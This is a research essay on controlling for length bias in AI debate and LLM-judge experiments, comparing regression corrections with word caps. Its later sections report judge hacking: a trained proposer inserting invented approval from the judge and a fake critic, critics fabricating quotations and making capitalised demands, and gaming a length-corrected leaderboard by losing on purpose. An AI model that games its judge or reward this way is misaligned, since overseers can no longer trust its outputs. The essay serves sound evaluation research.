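A more direct check is to shorten A's argument to about 90 words without removing any evidence, then show the debate to the same judge with no memory of the first reading. If the judge still gives A about 62%, the extra words were probably not the reason for the verdict. This costs very little with a model judge. The regression can then help researchers choose which verdicts to recheck, namely those that would change if the length term were removed.

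## What each method leaves confounded

A debater with more evidence usually writes a longer argument. Controlling for length, with a regression or a word cap, may therefore also remove some of the effect of the evidence. How much of that effect is removed depends on why the arguments differ in length.

### How evidence and length affect the verdict

In a debate about a hidden story, a debater's ability and its assigned side both affect how much evidence it presents. Evidence takes words, and some debaters also add words that carry no evidence. All of this can reach the verdict in three ways:

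- debater and side → evidence → verdict
- debater and side → evidence → length → verdict
- debater → padding → length → verdict

Length is usually a mediator between the evidence and the verdict. But if the judge has no verbosity bias, length is only a by-product of the evidence and doesn't affect the verdict.

The controlled direct effect is the effect that remains when the experimenter holds a mediator at a fixed value. For two debaters t and t′, it is

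E[V(t, d)] − E[V(t′, d)]

where V is 1 if the debater wins and 0 if it loses, d is a fixed difference in length from the opponent, and E is the average over debates. The total effect, by contrast, lets each debater write as much as it likes. Dubois and colleagues designed their length-controlled win rate to estimate the controlled direct effect at d = 0.

A regression estimates this effect correctly only if nothing unmeasured drives both length and the verdict, but in a debate the strength of the evidence drives both. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) repeats an old rule of thumb that analysts should not adjust for anything the treatment affects. Randomly assigning debaters to sides does not avoid the problem. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) explains that such an adjustment can make a treatment look effective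 in a randomised trial when it affects nobody.

The rule has exceptions. *Regression and Causality* (2020) gives an example in which adjusting for a later variable helps because an outside factor influenced both that variable and who got the treatment. This exception rarely applies to debate experiments, because the experimenters choose the debaters and sides themselves. Another textbook, *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), accepts adjusting for a mediator when the researcher wants the direct effect, but includes a case where the adjustment gives the wrong direct effect.

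A word limit avoids the assumption about unmeasured causes because the experimenter sets the length instead of estimating its effect. However, a debater can meet the limit by cutting filler, compressing an explanation or dropping a quotation. The formula above treats these as the same change in length, but they can lead to different verdicts.

### Four pieces of evidence against two

Suppose a judge has no verbosity bias. Each piece of evidence takes 30 words to state and adds 0.5 to the log-odds that the judge picks the side presenting it. In a typical debate, the side with the right answer (the honest side) has four pieces of evidence and its opponent has two. The honest side's log-odds of winning are (4 − 2) × 0.5 = 1.0, so it wins 73% of the time.

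An experimenter who records only verdicts and word counts might fit

log-odds that the honest side wins = θ + λ × (honest side's words − opponent's words)

to many debates in which the amount of evidence varies. Every 30 extra words come with 0.5 of log-odds, so the best fit is λ = 1/60 and θ = 0. The typical lead of 60 words then explains the honest side's whole advantage. When the experimenter sets the length difference to zero, the honest side's predicted win rate is 50%.

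The prediction is wrong because this judge ignores length. It would still favour the honest side if both arguments kept their evidence but had the same number of words. But the regression fits the data perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the mistake.

*A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why an adjusted estimate can differ from the total effect. The adjustment may block an effect that runs through the mediator, or it may introduce an unintended bias. This judge's verdicts do not depend on length, so the whole error is unintended bias from adjusting for a consequence of the evidence.

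In real debates, length also depends on habits unrelated to evidence. If those habits accounted for half of the variance in length differences, the regression would remove about half of the honest side's advantage and predict a win rate of about 62%.

A 60-word cap also produces 50% accuracy if both sides can present only two pieces of evidence of equal strength. Unlike the regression's prediction, this is how often judges who read the capped debates would actually be right. Judges who read the uncapped debates would still be right 73% of the time.

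The honest side can keep some of its advantage under the cap by choosing its strongest evidence. Suppose its four pieces are worth 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the opponent's two are worth 0.5 each. Without a cap, the honest side still wins 73% of debates. With the cap, its best two pieces give it a lead of 1.4 − 1.0 = 0.4, and it wins 60%. But the debater has to know which pieces are strongest, and in the wrong verdicts that Khan and colleagues reviewed, the most common debater error was choosing poor quotations.

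A cap can also help the honest side. If the honest side has one decisive quotation worth 1.5 and its opponent has four suggestive ones worth 0.5 each, the honest side wins 38% of debates without a cap. A 60-word cap limits the opponent to two quotations and raises that win rate to 62%.

### When the judge favours longer arguments

Now suppose the judge also adds 0.01 to the log-odds for every word by which one argument is longer than the other. The evidence is the same as before, with four equal pieces against two, so a judge without the bias would pick the honest side 73% of the time. That is the figure each method should recover. The table shows how often the honest side wins, or would win according to the regression:

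| Judge and arguments | No correction | Length regression | 60-word cap | 120-word cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias; honest side writes 120 words, opponent 60 | 73% | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| Bias; honest side writes 120 words, opponent 60 | 83% | 50% | 50% | 83% |
| Bias; honest side writes 120 words, opponent pads its 60 words to 180 | 60% | 73% | 50% | 73% |

The regression is right only in the row where the opponent pads. There, I assume the evidence is the same in every debate while the amount of padding varies, so the coefficient measures only the judge's bias. In the other two rows, length varies with the evidence, so the regression removes the effect of the evidence along with the effect of length.

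The 60-word cap removes the bias in every row but also removes half of the honest side's evidence. A 120-word cap leaves room for all of that evidence and does better, failing only in the middle row, where the opponent has nothing more to say and stays at 60 words. A 120-word minimum would fix this by forcing the opponent to pad, lowering the honest side's win rate to the correct 73%. But an experimenter who doesn't know how much evidence each side has can't tell in advance that 120 words is the right limit.

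### Measuring the evidence as well

If experimenters can measure the evidence, they can adjust for it too. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) show in *Play Favorites* how much such an adjustment can matter. They collected 5,364 answers from nine chatbots, had human annotators rate the quality of the answers, and had the same chatbots score them. The chatbots gave longer answers higher scores, but this association effectively disappeared once the regression included the human ratings.

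This suggests that the judges in that study mostly rewarded quality. But if the human annotators also favoured long answers, their ratings would already contain the bias, and controlling for the ratings would hide it. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes humans and models share such preferences.

The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) measures length bias by comparing model scores with human scores. It uses simulated scores for short written requests, with a length effect built in. Some correlation with length is legitimate in this example because useful content adds words, so only the models' excess over humans counts as bias. Length correlates at 0.38 with the human scores and at 0.56 with the model scores. A regression of the difference between model and human scores on length shows that the models' scores rise by 0.23 points more than the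 humans' for each standard deviation of length.

In a debate, people who have read the story could rate the strength of each side's evidence without seeing the verdict. The experimenter should not simply add these ratings to the regression and read off each debater's strength, since that would remove the credit a debater deserves for finding good evidence. *Estimation and Inference on Nonlinear and Heterogeneous Effects* (2017) describes a way around this, called sequential g-estimation. Applied to the biased judge in the middle row of the table, it would work as follows:

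1. Regress the judge's log-odds on evidence and length together. This gives 0.5 per piece of evidence and 0.01 per word.
2. Subtract only the length part. The honest side's log-odds fall from 1.6 to 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0.
3. Compare the sides on what remains, without adjusting for evidence. The honest side keeps its advantage of 1.0, or 73%.

Statistical adjustment needs some variation in the number of words per piece of evidence. If every piece took exactly 30 words, the regression could not separate the effect of evidence from the effect of length. The method also needs good ratings of the evidence, because a program can count verified quotations, but a count gives a decisive quotation the same weight as an irrelevant one.

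The experimenter could instead measure the judge's bias by changing the length of an argument while keeping its evidence. A model asked to change one feature of a text often changes others, for example by fixing typos, so *RATE* (2024) compares the rewritten text with a second rewrite that restores the original feature. For a debate, a model would lengthen an argument and then shorten the lengthened version, and the judge would see both rewrites against the same opponent. Typos would no longer distort the comparison, because both texts would have gone through the rewriting model. In RATE's tests on reward models, this method gave substantially different estimates from simply comparing texts with and without the feature.

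A simpler measure of length bias would be misleading in debates. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as a judge's accuracy when the right answer is longer minus its accuracy when the right answer is shorter. The unbiased judge in my example would be right 73% of the time when the honest side had two more pieces of evidence, and 27% when that side had two fewer. The judge would therefore score 46 points on this measure despite having no preference for length.

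The same study shows that judges can give too much weight to information. Its model judges assessed answers about images and tended to prefer the more informative one. They were right more than 65% of the time when this preference favored the wrong answer in 32% of cases, but barely beat guessing when it did so in half. A debater can likewise offer many accurate details that do not support its answer. If a statistical adjustment preserves all the influence of information, it will also preserve some of this undue influence.

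### Comparing answers of matched length

Among chatbot studies, Hu, Song and colleagues' *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) comes closest to directly comparing the two methods. They separate qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency, from the amount of information in an answer, which they estimate by conditional entropy (roughly, how much of the answer cannot be predicted from the question).

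Researchers tested this by changing one part while trying to keep the other constant. When they pasted an answer three times, its length tripled without adding information, and GPT-4 preferred the original. When they asked for more detail, the answers contained more information and won more often.

Hu and colleagues then built a benchmark that matches answers by length before the judge compares them. They had GPT-4 write five reference answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, in bands of 0–200 words, 200–400 words and so on up to 1,000. The judge compares a chatbot's answer with the reference from the same band. On these matched pairs, GPT-4's win rates differed from human evaluators' by less than 1.2 percentage points in all nine comparisons. On the ordinary AlpacaEval pairs, the regression-corrected win rates differed from the human ones by up to 24 points. The team concludes that correcting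 for length after the judgment is unreliable.

That conclusion is too strong, because the human votes on ordinary pairs were not corrected for length. The regression estimates what would happen if the answers were equally long, so it should disagree with people who compared answers of unequal length. A fairer test is to compare it with the human votes on matched pairs, which Hu and colleagues also report:

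| Chatbot and prompt | GPT-4 as judge, uncorrected | GPT-4 as judge, corrected by regression | Human votes, matched lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4, detailed | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4, detailed and logical | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 11.1% | 25.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 50.8% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed and logical | 56.5% | 42.6% | 51.6% |
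| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 13.2% | 31.0% | 8.6% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 42.7% | 38.5% | 40.0% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed and logical | 48.9% | 40.6% | 43.2% |

The corrected rate is closer to the matched human votes than the uncorrected rate is in six of the nine rows. But it rates the concise answers of the two weaker chatbots about 20 points too high. Those answers lost even to references of similar length, so shortness was not their main problem. The regression may have attributed their losses to length because nearly all of them were shorter than the baseline's answers, which left few answers of equal length to compare.

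The matched votes are also an imperfect standard. Two answers in the same band can differ by almost 200 words, and the references differ in more than length. GPT-4's 0–200-word references won 21% of comparisons against its ordinary answers, while its 600–800-word references won 71%. A chatbot that writes briefly is therefore compared with a reference that is weaker as well as shorter. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that changing an answer's length may alter its meaning or quality, and a word cap has the same problem.

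An experimenter can also match lengths without rewriting anything by keeping only pairs of about equal length. *reWordBench* (2025) used this to check that a modified reward model did not win just by choosing longer answers. Each test had 100 to 250 pairs that differed by at most three tokens, and among these the modified model's answers still won 52% to 58% of comparisons. The approach is less suitable for debates. In my example, equally long arguments contain equal amounts of evidence, so the experimenter would keep only the debates where the honest side had no advantage and would find a win rate of 50%.

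### What remains after a word cap

How the experimenter enforces a cap affects which evidence the judge sees. Take the honest side whose pieces are worth 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If it knows about the 60-word limit and chooses well, it keeps the best two and wins 60% of debates. If it doesn't know about the limit and a program discards every draft over 60 words, the judge sees whichever two pieces the surviving draft contains. Those pieces are of average strength, and the honest side wins 50%.

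Discarding whole debates when no draft fits the limit would be worse. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* gives the example of estimating education's effect on wages using only employed people. Education also affects who has a job, so the sample is no longer representative. Debates that survive a strict filter would likewise tend to be about questions that can be argued briefly. Khan and colleagues' truncation fallback avoided this because it always supplied an argument.

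Another of their filters probably gave debaters with the wrong answer more redrafts than debaters with the right one, and the judge could not see this. Debaters that had revised a draft sometimes mentioned the critique they had received, which the judge was not supposed to know about. The team noticed that debaters with the wrong answer did this more often, and sensibly rejected any draft containing the word "critique".

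Word limits also leave some differences in length. Khan and colleagues' range of 70 to 150 words allows an 80-word difference, which in my example would hold almost three pieces of evidence. A regression on the remaining differences would therefore still mix the effect of evidence with the effect of length, though on a smaller scale.

Neither a word limit nor a regression on length controls for ways of swaying a judge that don't require a longer argument. In the detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues, professional-sounding jargon moved verdicts an estimated 7.2 percentage points towards the side that used it, and repeatedly returning to one favourable fact moved them an estimated 9.2 points. Neither effect was statistically significant on its own.

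Speaking order may matter more. Judges in that study were right 63% of the time when the side with the right answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four mystery stories, and the right side always spoke first in the same two, which may have been easier. A regression on these data cannot separate the effect of order from that of story, but swapping the order within each story would have done so.

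Reducing the influence of length can also remove useful information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes work by Bu and colleagues on two ways of making reward models less sensitive to length. Both lowered the models' overall accuracy in predicting human preferences. On prompts where people preferred the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

### Ratings, protocols and single verdicts

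An experimenter who rates debaters has to decide whether finding more evidence should count as skill, and it usually should. Suppose two debaters each face an otherwise equal rival before the same biased judge. The first finds an extra piece of evidence in each debate, which is worth 0.5 for the evidence and 0.3 for the 30 words it takes. The second adds 80 words of filler, worth 0.8. Both gain 139 Elo points, although the first deserves 87 and the second none.

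A regression corrects both ratings if its length coefficient is 0.01 per word, the judge's true bias. If the coefficient is estimated from debates in which debaters with more evidence write more, it will be about 0.027. The researcher then gets no credit for the extra evidence, and the padder ends up 232 points below an equally good rival. A word limit that leaves room for the researcher's evidence requires no coefficient, but the resulting ranking applies only at that length.

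Randomly assigning word targets would remove some of the confounding. If a coin toss decides whether each debater is told to write 100 or 150 words, the evidence cannot have influenced the target. Comparing win rates under the two targets then gives a sound estimate of the effect of 50 more words. That effect is still not a measure of verbosity bias, because a debater with more evidence will use the extra space to present it.

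In a comparison of protocols, the main risk is that a word cap restricts one more than the other. Suppose the unbiased judge reads 120 words in total, and four pieces of evidence are available for the right answer and two for the wrong one. In a consultancy, a consultant arguing for the right answer presents all four pieces and convinces the judge 88% of the time. One arguing for the wrong answer presents two and convinces the judge 73% of the time, so the judge is right in the other 27%. Average accuracy is about 58%. In a debate, each side gets 60 words, which leaves room for two pieces of evidence, and accuracy is 50%.

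With 240 words in total, the consultants have nothing to add, so consultancy stays at 58%. The honest debater can present all four pieces, and debate rises to 73%. Which protocol does better depends on the word limit, even though each comparison gives both protocols the same amount of text. Adjusting for the length difference between the two sides would not remove the effect of the tighter limit, because both debaters write 60 words under it.

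A length correction is weakest on single verdicts. In each of two debates, a judge might give 73% to a 120-word argument over a 60-word one. In the first, the judge has no bias and the longer argument has two more pieces of evidence. In the second, the evidence is equal and the judge likes long arguments. Any formula that uses only word counts and verdicts will correct both in the same way, even though the first verdict should stand and the second should be a tie. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter has to read the arguments, or rewrite one and ask the judge again.

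If a word limit holds both arguments to 60 words, a difference in length cannot have decided the verdict, but the honest side may have lost because its best evidence did not fit. Rerunning the question with a higher limit would show whether the verdict depends on the limit.

### Using a cap and a regression together

Experimenters can cap the length of arguments and then use a regression to adjust for the differences that remain. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) does something similar with chatbots. It introduces a method for controlling answer length during training, then ranks the trained models with a Bradley–Terry regression that includes relative length. After this adjustment, the method still beat two competing ones. It also did better when a second judge model was used, so the result does not depend on one judge.

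Combining the methods helps mainly because a smaller difference in length reduces the error from a wrong length coefficient. In my example, the regression may subtract about 0.027 log-odds per word when the judge's bias is only 0.01. If one side writes 60 more words, the correction is too large by 1.0, enough to turn a 73% win rate into an even match. If a cap reduces the difference to 20 words, the error is 0.33, which shifts an even match by about eight percentage points.

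Capped debates vary little in length, so it is better to estimate the length coefficient separately, from arguments rewritten to different lengths. The experimenter can then apply it to the capped debates and report the results with and without the correction. If the correction changes the ranking of debaters, the remaining differences in length matter too much to ignore.

No published study appears to have tested a word limit and a regression adjustment on the same debates. A good test would use the same questions, debaters and judge with no limit, a tight limit and a generous one, and would use regression to correct the verdicts from the unlimited debates. Because the experimenter knows the right answers, the test could show whether the corrected verdicts are more accurate than those from the limited debates. People should also rate the evidence in every argument. Without those ratings,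 a fall in the honest side's win rate could mean that a method had removed either verbosity bias or evidence.

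## How debaters game each method

A word cap or length correction that works on debaters not trained to win may fail on debaters that are. Training rewards whatever persuades the judge, so when length no longer helps, debaters learn other ways to persuade it. This can lead to judge hacking, in which a debater wins more often by exploiting the judge's errors and the verdicts become less accurate. A rising win rate alone does not show judge hacking, since a debater that finds better evidence also wins more often.

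Researchers have tested word limits against this kind of gaming in debates, but they have tested statistical adjustment only on chatbots. Claims about how trained debaters would game statistical adjustment are therefore mostly inference.

### Training a critic under a word cap

In the experiment Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026, a proposer solved a competition-style mathematics problem and a critic then argued against the solution. One model, of roughly the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the proposer's final answer was correct, voting eight times on each debate. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. Reinforcement learning changed the debating model but not the judge.

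The critic was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The prompt stated the limit, and a critic that exceeded it lost reward in proportion to the excess. The critic's private reasoning did not count towards the limit. For comparison, the team trained a proposer with the same judge and no critic.

The team had an answer key but used it only to measure what was happening. It compared the judge's verdicts with the key by the Matthews correlation coefficient,

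MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

where TP and TN count the correct solutions that the judge accepted and the wrong ones that it rejected, and FP and FN count the wrong solutions that it accepted and the correct ones that it rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with correctness scores about 0. Plain accuracy would be misleading here. When three quarters of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts nearly everything is right about 75% of the time.

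Without a critic, the proposer learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and the share of correct solutions peaked and then declined. With a capped critic, the judge's MCC held up much longer. The proposer's accuracy on problems not used in training peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without a critic. A proposer rewarded directly from the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with the answer key.

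The cap seems to have been necessary for this. Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the experiment that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in the preliminary runs where an uncapped critic took over. They have published no curves for those runs, so it is hard to tell how quickly accuracy collapsed or how long the critiques had become.

### How much of the result is due to the cap

The published debate curves pool four runs, one for each word limit and one with a different prompt for the critic. The team reports that the runs were similar enough to combine, but readers cannot use the pooled curves to choose between the 50-word and 150-word limits. The team also acknowledges that its calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the two-point difference in peak accuracy look more certain than it is.

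Slower learning may also explain some of the delay in judge hacking. To keep the two-player training stable, the team cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. The proposer in a debate therefore changed less per training step than the proposer trained without a critic. However, slower learning would not readily explain the higher peak.

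A second experiment is less exposed to this problem because it compares debates with debates. The team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to under 50 words. The judge's verdicts then deteriorated faster, but the decline was slower when the proposer could reply to the critique. With that reply, the proposer became nearly as accurate as in the two-turn debates with the ordinary judge. Opposition therefore seems to contribute to the proposer's accuracy.

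The length limit applied to critiques and replies but not to the original solution. It handicapped the critic, who speaks second and can adapt its attack to what the proposer has written, but it did not make the two sides' texts equal in length. The proposer could still benefit from a long solution if the judge prefers longer texts.

When trained without a critic or restrictions on its output, the proposer learned to insert comments in the voices of the judge and an imaginary critic, all agreeing that the solution was right. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. In one published example, the proposer miscounted the possible orders in which a secretary could type some letters, then added several rounds of invented approval, and the real judge accepted the answer.

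A limit on length would leave less room for this, but a limit without an opponent doesn't seem to be enough. When Kenton and colleagues made a lone proposer write numbered steps, each with a character limit, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. They suspect the format diverted effort from the mathematics. Adding a critic that did not learn was also no better than having no critic. Although such a critic cannot learn to hack the judge, the proposer can presumably learn to get past the critic.

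### What gets through in 150 words

A short critique can be excellent. In one debate with a 100-word limit, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression and calculated it at a point the variables could never reach. The critic explained why the point was unreachable in about 80 words, and the judge ruled against the proposer. In another debate, the critic invented a contradiction in a correct solution about logarithms. The judge reworked the algebra and rejected the objection.

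During training, the critic settled on two approaches. It pointed out steps that the proposer had actually skipped, which often convinced the judge, and it complained about ambiguities in the question, such as whether a number had to be real. The second approach seldom won a majority of the eight votes, but it sometimes won a few, which still earned some reward because the reward was based on the share of votes. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even in the runs where its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions.

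With 150 words, the critic also turned to bold type and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues' post describes the critic demanding, in capital letters, a verdict against the proposer over an alleged catastrophic flaw. These tactics take few words. A 50-word cap leaves less space for them, but also less for explaining a subtle error, which the team calls the main drawback of its caps.

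With the weakened judge, the critic went further and routinely bluffed, either by inventing quotations from the proposer's solution or by claiming that the proposer had misread the question. The judge had both the solution and the question and could have checked these claims, but it was easily swayed. When the proposer could reply, it also began using bold type, capitals and accusations, even as the judge's decisions improved.

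Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. Wells and colleagues limited each piece of text their models generated to 768 tokens, or very roughly 600 words. Kenton and colleagues think this limit, which was not meant to counter verbosity, was meant to weaken models that had already mastered most of the problems.

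The critic in that experiment learned to harshly condemn every solution, usually as an incomplete proof. When it had two turns, it would agree with the solution in the first and attack it in the second, after the proposer's last chance to reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The looser word limit may have contributed, but the two studies also used different models, problems and judges, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of raising the limit from 150 words to 600.

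Even so, the proposer in Wells and colleagues' experiment kept getting better at mathematics. This can happen because training depends on differences in reward. Suppose that, after a harsh critique, the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. A correct solution still earns 0.2 more on average than a wrong one, so training will favour it. The proposer stops learning only when the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge accepts correct and wrong solutions equally rarely.

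Kenton and colleagues accept a dishonest critic for much the same reason. They plan to keep only the proposer's first answer from the debate, so they compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of guilt. This is reasonable for training a proposer, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular verdict is right, because a judge that rejects 70% of correct solutions gives bad verdicts even if the proposer is learning well.

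### Which tricks a quote checker could catch

Kenton and colleagues did not use a quote checker. In a mathematics debate, a checker would compare the critic's quotations with the question and the proposer's solution. The judge can already see both, but the weakened judge missed the invented quotations, so an automatic check could help. In a display like the one Michael and colleagues used, an invented line would lack the highlight that marks a genuine quotation.

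The last two columns of this table are inferences from how the two devices work:

| What the critic did | Would a word cap stop it? | Could a quote checker catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote very long critiques | Yes | No |
| Invented quotations from the solution | No, a false quotation can be short | Yes, if the critic has to mark its quotations |
| Claimed that the proposer had misread the question | No | Partly, by confirming what the question says |
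| Called a complete solution incomplete | No | No |
| Complained about ambiguous wording | No | No, the quoted wording may be genuine |
| Used bold type, capitals and demands | Only by leaving less room | No |

A critic that loses votes for invented quotations could paraphrase instead. It might write that the proposer "divides by zero in the third line" without quoting the line, and the program would have no quotation to check. If the experimenter required a verified quotation for every alleged error, the critic would have to quote something the proposer wrote, though it could still misdescribe it.

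The checker would also need some changes for mathematics. Khan and colleagues' program ignores punctuation, which is mostly harmless in a science-fiction story, but ignoring a minus sign or a decimal point in an equation would let a false quotation pass.

Bold type and capitals are easier to remove from a critique than a word like "catastrophic". A program can strip out this formatting before the judge reads the critique, without losing any content except perhaps where capital letters stand for mathematical objects.

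### Persuasive tactics on human judges

Kenton and colleagues used a model as the judge, and people might be harder to fool with capital letters. The October 2026 study by Liu and colleagues tested subtler tactics on people. These included wordiness, jargon, repeatedly returning to an opening point, and logical fallacies such as attacking a distorted version of the opponent's claim.

We can tell from the design which of these manipulations a word cap would have blocked. Each debate had six turns. The two opening accounts of the story stayed the same, and the team rewrote only one side's later argument and rebuttal. A template specified the purpose of each sentence. In the wordy version, the argument grew from three sentences to five and the rebuttal from five to seven, to make room for the additional reason. The other three manipulations kept the original number of sentences and the same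 evidence.

A word limit might therefore have blocked the wordy version, but the others would probably have fitted under any limit that allowed the originals. Fallacies moved verdicts by an estimated 7.1 percentage points, and the three compact tactics averaged about 7.8, compared with 11.1 for wordiness. These estimates are too uncertain to show that wordiness was the strongest tactic. Quote checking would not have helped against any of the tactics, because the team told the debaters not to invent facts.

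Few judges noticed the manipulation. When asked after their verdicts, 30% of those who had read a manipulated debate could say which side was biased, and 11% could name the kind of bias. Those who identified the biased side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Spotting the tactic may have protected them from it, but people who have just voted against a debater may also be more willing to call it biased.

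Screening the debates and leaving the opponent's replies unchanged probably enlarged these effects, as they did for wordiness. The debaters also used the tactics only because their prompts told them to. The study shows that people are susceptible to the tactics, while Kenton and colleagues show that training can produce such tactics against a model. Neither study shows a debater learning through training to use tactics that work on people.

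### Asking a chatbot for more detail

AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, provides the best test of whether a length correction resists gaming. Its developers at first left length uncorrected because human raters had a similar preference for long answers. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, chatbots exploited this preference in ways the benchmark's developers thought people would not have rewarded. When Dubois and colleagues introduced their correction, the chatbots that lost the most places were open models trained on human preferences. This is consistent with the suspicion that the models' developers had been exploiting length, but doesn't prove it.

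To test the correction, the team gave six chatbots three versions of each instruction. One asked for a concise answer with all the necessary information, one was the standard version, and one asked for as much detail as possible. A score that is hard to game should hardly change. The table shows how far each win rate, in per cent, moved between the concise and the detailed version:

| Chatbot | Uncorrected, concise to detailed | Corrected, concise to detailed |
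|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.9 to 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 23.0 to 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 to 23.2 | 21.6 to 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 18.2 to 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 to 12.8 | 15.8 to 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 to 2.9 | 4.5 to 6.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo is also the baseline, so it scores 50% with the standard prompt. By being wordier, it could gain 14.3 points before the length correction but only 1.6 after it. Across the chatbots, the correction cut the standard deviation between the three prompts from 25% of the score to 10%.

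The correction worked much less well for some of the others. The gap between Claude 2.1's concise and detailed answers shrank only from 15.2 to 12.1 points, and the older GPT-4's from 13.8 to 12.2. Asking for detail still raised the corrected scores of five of the six chatbots compared with their standard versions. Part of the increase may be deserved, since detailed answers can contain more useful information, but a developer who wanted a better score would still ask for detail.

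The test is also mild, because the chatbots followed a single instruction and nobody trained them to raise the corrected score. A debater in training would try thousands of variations and keep those that raised its score.

### Losing on purpose

Dubois and colleagues also tried to game their own length correction. They cut almost all of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The judge rated the shortened answers poorly, and the uncorrected win rate was 3.7%. But because every bad result now came with a very short answer, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% if GPT-4's answers were as long as the baseline's.

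Because of this attack, the team's fitting procedure keeps the length coefficient small. The regression attributes poor results to the chatbot first and uses length only to explain what remains. This reduced the score to 12.2% and had almost no effect on honest chatbots, but the attack still more than tripled the uncorrected score.

The attack as carried out would not have raised anyone's leaderboard rank, because versions of GPT-4 that simply answered the instructions had corrected win rates of 30% or more. But the attack shows that the formula can be manipulated, and a better choice of which answers to cut might raise a model's rank.

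Simpler corrections respond very differently to the same attack. When win rates were calculated separately for longer and shorter answers and then averaged, the score rose by 40.8 points, probably because the few good answers left intact made up nearly all of the longer group, which counts for half the average however small it is. Dividing the win rate by a function of length limited the gain to 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression, but that method was easier to game by asking for detail.

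A debater could try something similar if its rating depended on a length correction. Suppose it has a strong case on half of the questions, where it wins 73% of debates, and a weak case on the other half, where it wins 27%. If it tries on every question, its win rate is 50%. If it gives up on the weak half and writes ten words there instead of 100, it wins only 5% of those debates and its overall win rate drops to 39%. A regression on length alone would attribute the extra losses to brevity and give it a corrected win rate of 73%, its win rate at normal length.

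A minimum length, like Khan and colleagues' 70 words, would prevent this. A good estimate of each question's difficulty, taken from other debaters, would also prevent it by showing that the abandoned debates were the difficult ones.

### Training on corrected verdicts

How debaters game the correction depends on when the experimenter applies it. If debaters train on the judge's raw verdicts and the experimenter corrects only the final ratings, the debaters have no way or reason to learn the formula. They will learn to exploit the judge at whatever length works best, and the experimenter will then try to remove the effects from the ratings. If the corrected verdict is the reward, training will reward exploiting weaknesses in the correction as well as in the judge. No published debate experiment appears to have trained debaters this way, so the following examples are inferences from the formula.

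Take the correction φ · tanh(d/σ), with φ = 0.6 and σ = 40 words, and a judge who adds 0.01 to the log-odds for every extra word. If the two sides are otherwise equal, padding has these effects on the corrected verdict:

| Extra words | Judge's bias | Correction | Net gain in log-odds | Corrected chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.08 | 48% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.46 | −0.06 | 49% |
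| 80 | 0.80 | 0.58 | +0.22 | 56% |
| 200 | 2.00 | 0.60 | +1.40 | 80% |

Padding helps the debater only above about 52 extra words, because the length correction levels off while this judge's preference for longer arguments keeps growing. The debater can learn this without knowing the formula if it occasionally writes a very long argument during training and is rewarded for it. By contrast, the penalty that Kenton and colleagues used grows with every word over the limit.

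The experimenter could replace the curve with a straight line, but the coefficient might still be wrong for the new debaters because it reflects what longer arguments used to contain. Dubois and colleagues note that a feature such as length may predict preferences at first and become less predictive once developers optimise for the metric.

Suppose a piece of evidence takes 30 words and raises the log-odds that a judge who likes long arguments assigns to the debater's side by 0.8. If untrained debaters wrote more only when they had more evidence, a regression fitted to their debates will attribute the whole 0.8 to length. A debater trained on the corrected verdict then gains 0.8 from the judge for each new piece of evidence and loses 0.8 to the correction, so it has no reason to present more evidence than it needs to avoid looking foolish. It gains more from any trick that sways the judge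 without adding words.

Refitting the regression during training would help, but only if the difference in length between the debaters still varies. When a model debates a copy of itself, that difference is usually close to zero, so the correction removes almost nothing, even if both sides write more as training continues. If a critic always writes 200 words more than the proposer and also speaks last, the regression cannot separate the effect of the extra words from the effect of speaking last.

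### Features that nobody measured

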